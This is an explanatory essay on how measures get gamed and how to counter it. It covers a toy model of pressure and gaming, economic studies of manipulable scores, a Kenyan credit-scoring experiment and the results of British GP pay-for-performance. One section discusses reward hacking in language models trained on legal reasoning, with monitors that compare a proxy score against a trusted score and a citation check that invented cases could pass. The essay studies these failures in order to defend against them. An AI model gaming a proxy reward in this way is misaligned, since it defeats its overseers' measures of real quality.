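The right remedy depends on how a measure fails, and how strongly to apply it depends on how fast the harm from gaming grows with pressure. A toy model shows how these two choices affect each other. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real hospital or language model.

### One agent and one measure

An agent with settled habits can add two things to them: real work, x, and gaming, g. The measure cannot tell them apart. Gaming does little harm in small amounts but a lot in large ones:

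score = x + g

goal = x − 0.1 × g²

Departing from its habits subtracts (λ/2) × (x² + g²) from the agent's payoff. In a hospital, λ reflects how hard it is to change routines. In training, it resembles the strength of a KL penalty, although that penalty depends on probabilities rather than squared distances. The agent increases each kind of effort until one more unit would subtract as much as the point it earns, which happens when x and g both equal 1/λ. We call this number the pressure, s.

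| Pressure s | Real work | Gaming | Score | Gain in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 | −7.5 |

The score keeps rising as pressure increases, but the goal peaks at a pressure of 5. If the pressure is 15, the principal can triple λ to bring it down to 5. A threshold target of 10 has the same effect, because the easiest way to score 10 is to add five units of each kind of effort and stop. Both remedies cut gaming from 15 units to 5, but gaming still makes up half the score, because neither remedy makes it less attractive relative to real work. A threshold also has to be low enough to help, since a target of 30 does as much damage as a pressure of 15.

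Inspections can change the mix of work and gaming. If they double the cost of gaming, the agent does half as much gaming as work, and at a pressure of 5 the goal gains 4.4 instead of 2.5. The best pressure rises to 20, where the goal gains 10. A principal who gets better at catching gaming can therefore use stronger incentives.

### Adding a second measure

Suppose the principal adds a second measure that goes down when the agent uses the known trick, g. Like most measures, it has a flaw of its own, a new trick h that costs the agent as much effort as the old one:

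second score = x − g + h

If the principal rewards the sum of the two scores, g cancels out and the total is 2x + h. The agent now chooses x = 2s, g = 0 and h = s. An inspector looking for the old form of gaming would find none and might conclude that gaming had stopped.

Whether the goal benefits depends on how harmful the new trick is. The table compares four rules at a pressure of 5. The new trick is as harmful as the old one in one column and ten times as harmful in the other.

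| Reward | x | g | h | Goal if h does harm of 0.1h² | Goal if h does harm of h² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum of both | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | −15.0 |
| Average of both | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.4 | −1.3 |
| Lower of the two | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

Rewarding the sum of the two scores has the most extreme results, partly because it doubles the reward for real work and so increases the pressure as well as changing the measurement. Using the average removes this doubling. Rewarding the lower score makes the agent raise both scores together, so the agent uses a little of each trick, which limits the damage if one trick turns out to be very harmful.

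The principal also has to choose the strength again after adding a measure. If the principal rewards the sum of the two scores, the best pressure is 10 when the new trick is as harmful as the old one, but only 1 when it is ten times as harmful. In the second case, rewarding the sum improves the goal by at most 1, and rewarding the lower score improves it by at most 1.5. The original measure alone improved it by 2.5 at its best pressure, so the principal would do better to remove the second measure than to keep adjusting the strength.

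### When agents start from different places

Thresholds and penalties have different effects when agents start from different scores. Suppose three hospitals start with scores of 8, 0 and −10, and λ is 0.2. Under a threshold scheme, passing a score of 10 is worth 10 to each hospital. Under the alternative, each hospital earns one point of reward for every point of score, so the pressure is 5.

| Starting score | Response to the threshold | Goal gain with threshold | Goal gain with reward per point |
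|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Adds 1 unit each of work and gaming | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0 | Adds 5 units of each | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −10 | Gives up, since passing would cost 20 | 0 | 2.5 |

The reward per point produces more than twice the total gain. But it also pushes the best hospital to do more, which may take effort from its unmeasured work. A threshold suits a principal who wants everyone to meet a minimum they can all achieve.

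In the toy model every agent mixes work and gaming equally, but real people often choose one or the other. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) models people who know the threshold and the chance of detection. They improve, manipulate their results or do nothing, whichever benefits them most, and anyone caught manipulating can never pass.

Suppose passing has a payoff of 10, from which honest improvement subtracts 1 for each missing point and faking subtracts 1 in total. If inspectors catch 30% of fakers, faking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. Someone three points short would gain 7 by improving, and so improves, while someone six points short would gain only 4, and so fakes. If inspectors catch 60%, faking is worth only 3, and anyone less than seven points short improves. A principal who raises the threshold without improving detection may therefore lead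 people to fake who would otherwise have improved.

### How much weight to give a score that people can inflate

Lenders, colleges and search engines use scores more to judge people or websites than to motivate them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much weight such a score should get. In the model, each person has a true level of the trait being scored, which the decision-maker wants to know, and an ability to game the score. In the simplest case, the two are unrelated. The more weight, β, the decision-maker puts on the score, the more people inflate it.

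Let k be the spread in gaming at full weight, divided by the spread in true levels. As a share of the error from ignoring the score and treating everyone alike, the average squared error is

error = (1 − β)² + k² × β⁴

The first term is the loss from responding too little to true differences. The second is the loss from gaming, which grows quickly as β rises because people game more and each unit of gaming counts for more.

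A naive decision-maker estimates the weight from data collected before anyone had a reason to game the measure, which here gives a weight of 1. A more careful one collects new data after people have responded, estimates the weight again, and repeats this until the estimate stops changing, but the resulting weight still isn't the best one.

| k | Error at a weight of 1 | Settled weight and its error | Best weight and its error |
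|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85, error 0.15 | 0.77, error 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68, error 0.32 | 0.59, error 0.29 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.50, error 0.50 | 0.42, error 0.46 |

When k is 1, the naive decision-maker does no better than one who ignores the score. When k is 2, the naive decision-maker does four times worse.

At the settled weight, the decision-maker is making the best use of the data, so lowering the weight slightly loses almost no information. It also reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate. In this simple case, the best weight is always between about 79% and 100% of the settled one, so a decision-maker could find the settled weight and then cut it by up to a fifth. Most of the benefit comes from taking gaming into account at all. When k is 1, this further cut reduces the error by only about 9%.

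The reduced weight is hard to maintain. If a college gives a test a weight of 0.59, applicants game it less, and refitting the formula to the new data gives a weight of 0.74. An analyst who updates the formula every year would therefore undo the reduction. Competition also discourages a reduced weight, because a single bank that underuses credit scores loses business to its rivals, while borrowers keep gaming the scores because other banks still use them.

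Repeatedly re-estimating the weight may not make it settle either. In the same equations with k = 3, a decision-maker who starts with a weight of 1 would move to 0.10, then 0.92, then 0.12, and eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13. After a year of low weight, the data look trustworthy, so the decision-maker relies on them heavily and people start gaming again.

Sometimes it is better to raise the weight than to discount it. A college may value the ability to prepare for a test because it helps students in later courses. When k is 1 and this gaming ability varies as much as true levels do, the best weight is higher than the settled one if the ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to predict. An employer who wants more output may also prefer a higher weight, because the incentive itself is useful. Frankel and Kartik's discount is a rule for judging people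 accurately, so a regulator who also wants hospitals to work harder should not apply it mechanically.

### When everyone games in a predictable way

The discount is necessary because people differ in how much they game. If everyone added ten points to a score, the decision-maker could subtract ten. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) develop this case in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. They assume that everyone faces the same known cost of gaming, and show that the right correction depends on the kind of cost.

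Suppose a lender's formula adds 0.6 to a predicted outcome for each point of some measure. If the difficulty of gaming depends on the number of points added, everyone adds the same number. If that number is ten, each prediction is 6 too high, and the lender can keep the weight and subtract 6 from every prediction. If the difficulty depends on the percentage added, as it might when firms exaggerate their accounts, people with larger true values add more points, and the lender has to reduce the weight. With a weight of 0.5, people might inflate the measure by 20%, and 0.5 × 1.2 restores the intended effect of 0.6 per point of the true value.

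Hennessy and Goodhart also examine ridge regression, a common form of regularization that penalizes the sum of the squared weights. When the cost of gaming grows with the square of the points added, and is the same for every measure, the error from gaming is proportional to this sum. Halving every weight cuts the error to a quarter, so the penalty gives some protection against gaming even though statisticians use it for other reasons. But smaller weights also make predictions about honest people less accurate. Subtracting the predicted gaming avoids this loss of accuracy.

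Statisticians usually choose the strength of a ridge penalty by cross-validation, fitting the formula to part of the old data and testing it on the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that this does not detect the error from gaming. Nobody had a reason to game when the old data were collected, so no part of them contains that error. A held-out sample needs to come from after the remedy took effect, or from a trial in which people face the same incentives.

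Even if a lender corrects perfectly for gaming, people still waste effort on it. The lender expects everyone to inflate the measure, so anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. A statistician who cares only about accuracy will therefore choose a weaker penalty than one who also counts this wasted effort. Averaging several formulas can reduce the waste. If two formulas of the same kind each rely on a different measure with the same weight, averaging them halves the effort people put into gaming, because two small distortions take less effort than one large one.

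### A test with 1,557 people in Kenya

Both theories require someone to know how easily people can fake each measure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this in Kenya with an app similar to those lenders use to calculate credit scores. The app recorded how people used their phones, and the researchers offered randomly chosen participants money to change particular habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts. Participants could change outgoing communications more easily than incoming ones, texts more easily than calls, and the average length of their calls more easily than how much that length varied.

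The researchers then built formulas to guess things such as a person's income or intelligence, and paid participants if the app placed them in a chosen group. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone the app classified as a high earner. The researchers told some participants more about the formula than they told others. Revealing it reduced the accuracy of standard formulas by an average of 23%, but accuracy fell by only about 8% for formulas that accounted for how hard each habit was to fake.

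The experiment is good evidence that a decision-maker can publish a formula without making it useless. It also gives a practical alternative to secrecy, which protects a formula only until people work it out. The researchers could pay people to reveal how easily they could change each habit, but a hospital regulator would find it harder to run an experiment that paid staff to falsify waiting times. The regulator could still give more weight to measures that are hard to fake. Frankel and Kartik suggest, for example, that a credit score should rely more on the length of someone's credit history than on how much of their current credit they use, if the length of the history is harder to change.

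### Watching for the peak

In the toy model, the best pressure is easy to find because the goal has a formula. A developer without such a formula has to estimate the best pressure by training at several strengths and checking each model with a held-out measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies reward hacking in models trained on legal reasoning, describes two ways to compare a proxy with a trusted score during a single run.

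The first is a rolling correlation between the two scores over recent training steps. A value near 1 means that they are rising and falling together, and a value near or below zero is a warning. The second is the regret gap:

regret gap = proxy gain − α × true gain

Here α is the number of points the proxy gained for each true point during the first tenth of training, a period in which the researchers assume the two scores move together. If α is 2 and the proxy has since gained 20 points while the true score has gained 6, the gap is 8.

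The two checks would lead to different decisions in the toy model. At a pressure of 5, the proxy has gained 10 and the goal 2.5. If α is 2, the gap is already 5, although the goal is at its maximum. The rolling correlation stays high until about this point and turns negative soon after. The gap is an early warning that gaming is growing, while the correlation is a better guide to when to stop. In a real run, noise would make both signals less clear.

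Both checks also need a trusted score, and a quick substitute may be easy to fool. The same paper describes an automatic check of legal citations that tests whether the volume, year and page number are possible for a known series of law reports. An invented case with plausible numbers would pass, so the paper recommends the check only as a quick filter before a search of a legal database.

How hard to optimize a measure also depends on how much the best options differ from the rest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that optimization remains useful when very large differences in true quality are more common than very large errors in the measure. If a few candidates are vastly better than the rest and the measurement errors are modest, the highest score probably belongs to one of those few, so a principal who stopped at a merely good score would give up a lot. If the errors are more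 extreme than the differences in quality, the highest score is more likely to be the result of an error.

### Using machine-learning remedies in institutions

In 2022, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that institutions adopt equivalents of regularization, random noise and early stopping. These methods keep machine-learning models from overfitting, which means learning the quirks of their training data instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* turns this idea into advice for managers and adds that a measure should be no more complex than an organisation can oversee.

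The proposals are most useful as a reminder to restrain optimization as well as improve measurement. They are less reliable as designs, because people respond to the restraint itself. For example, Sohl-Dickstein suggests, as a form of regularization, a court fee that rises with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation brings. A company with 100 lawsuits would pay 10,000 units. If it split into ten companies with ten lawsuits each, they would pay 1,000 in total, whereas a language model cannot split itself up to reduce a KL penalty.

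Adding randomness works in institutions as well as in machine learning, but for a different reason. Noise in training stops a model from relying on accidental details, while random audits work mainly because people fear getting caught. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review cites research in which each dollar spent on random tax audits brought in up to six dollars through deterrence, and audited taxpayers remained more honest for at least five years. This evidence is better than most of what the article offers, but it supports an old method of enforcement more than the analogy with machine learning.

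Some of the article's other examples fit the technical terms loosely. It describes minimum targets as a form of early stopping, but they are thresholds. Early stopping requires managers to use a separate measure to decide when to stop. Intel's case is closer to this. According to the article, Intel had long pursued faster processor clock speeds, found that they caused overheating and did little to improve actual performance, and adopted a broader set of measures.

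The article's example of regularization at Netflix is also mostly a change of measure. The company stopped relying on total hours viewed and began dividing them by a programme's length, so a long series no longer has an automatic advantage. The new measure may well be better, but it does not limit how hard anyone pursues it.

The advice about complexity is more useful. The article describes how JPMorgan Chase adopted a complex model of trading risk, in which spreadsheet errors understated the risk by half. Traders exploited the model, and risk managers lacked the tools to notice. The bank lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The same caution applies to anyone who adds measures to a scorecard or criteria to a rubric without adding people to check them.

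These are selected stories about companies, with no comparison groups, so they can't show that the methods caused the results. The article warns that managers need to adapt the methods because people have "agency and complex motivations" that algorithms lack.

### What happened when Britain stopped paying family doctors for targets

British general practices offer a better test of what happens when an institution stops optimizing a measure. The Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in 2004, originally tied 20% to 25% of a practice's income to more than 150 indicators. The NHS stopped paying for many of them in 2014, and Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of these changes. The table shows the median difference, in percentage points, between recorded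 quality and the level expected from earlier trends.

| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The gains from payment mostly faded within three years compared with the existing trend, and ending payment was followed by a large fall. Across the 14 sets of indicators for which the review has data on both changes, the median was 1.4 points above the trend three years after payment began and 3.9 points below it three years after payment ended. The small decline in work that practices were never paid for is consistent with some neglect, but it might have other causes.

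*Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland, which abolished its financial incentive scheme for primary care, with England, which kept it. Three years after abolition, 10 of 16 indicators had fallen relative to England. The share of people with serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan fell by 40.2 percentage points, and foot checks for people with diabetes fell by 22.8. Flu vaccination and drug treatment to prevent blood clots in heart patients showed no significant difference.

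Some of this decline may be in record-keeping. Doctors recorded both care plans and foot checks by ticking a box, and may have stopped ticking it while still doing the work. The share of people with high blood pressure whose readings were under control fell by 13.7 percentage points. But that indicator counts patients as failures if nobody measured their blood pressure in the past year, so the fall does not prove that dangerously high readings became that much more common. Scotland abolished the scheme partly to free doctors' time, but the study did not measure how they used it, so patients may have lost useful checks, gained better consultations, or both.

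A model keeps what it has learned after training stops, including any unwanted behavior, whereas people can return to their old habits when a government stops paying them. In the toy model, removing the reward returns both x and g to zero, so the principal loses the real work along with the gaming. People may even do less than they did before the payment was introduced. Morales and colleagues mention the theory that payment can crowd out a professional's own motivation, and if so, removing the payment would not immediately restore it. A government that wants less gaming may do better to reduce a payment gradually, and keep measuring, than to abolish it at once.

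Developers can also train the same model at five penalty strengths, measure how far each version has moved from the reference policy, and discard the four worst. Governments can't rerun a year, but they can try different strengths at the same time in randomly chosen regions. People may hear about the trial and change their behaviour in anticipation, as the German bank employees did when they delayed sales. Ordinary training doesn't reward models for holding back in this way.

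### Matching the remedy to the failure

Before choosing a remedy, the people setting a measure can spend an afternoon trying to cheat it. Manheim calls this pre-gaming and recommends building in safeguards against whatever it reveals. He also describes a failure that adjusting the remedy's strength cannot fix, in which the people setting the measure disagree about the goal. Schools, for example, are supposed to prepare pupils for jobs, encourage curiosity and produce informed citizens, and a measure that suits one of these aims may work against another.

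For each kind of failure, the table gives a first remedy, the place where gaming is most likely to reappear, and a check to set up beforehand. When several failures occur together, a principal should start with the most harmful one and reassess after each change.

| Failure | First remedy to try | Where gaming may move | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in the measure (regressional) | Average independent measures, or discount the score | Errors that all the measures share | Effective number of judges, and a random sample compared with a different kind of evidence |
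| Pressure beyond the familiar range (extremal) | KL penalty, early stopping, smaller search or lower threshold | Flaws that are already common in familiar behaviour | Held-out measure at several strengths |
| A measure that accompanies the goal without producing it (causal) | A measure closer to the goal | Shortcuts in the new measure | Small trial to see whether raising the measure improves the goal |
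| Deliberate manipulation (adversarial) | Random inspections, and less weight on data that are easy to fake | Accurate records of bad work | Later outcomes of randomly chosen cases, and the number of cases excluded |
| Neglect of unmeasured work | Smaller reward, or a measure of the neglected work | Work that falls between the measures | Trends in unrewarded tasks |
| Crowding at a cut-off | Several bands, or a charge for each unit beyond the limit | The edge of each new band | Full distribution of results before and after |
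| Good scores that hide a serious weakness | All-or-nothing rule for the essential quality | Work that only just meets the rule | Share of cases that fail on the essential quality, judged independently |
| Disagreement about the goal | Agreement on the goal before anyone chooses a measure | Aims that the agreement left out | Results that each party would count as a failure, written down in advance |
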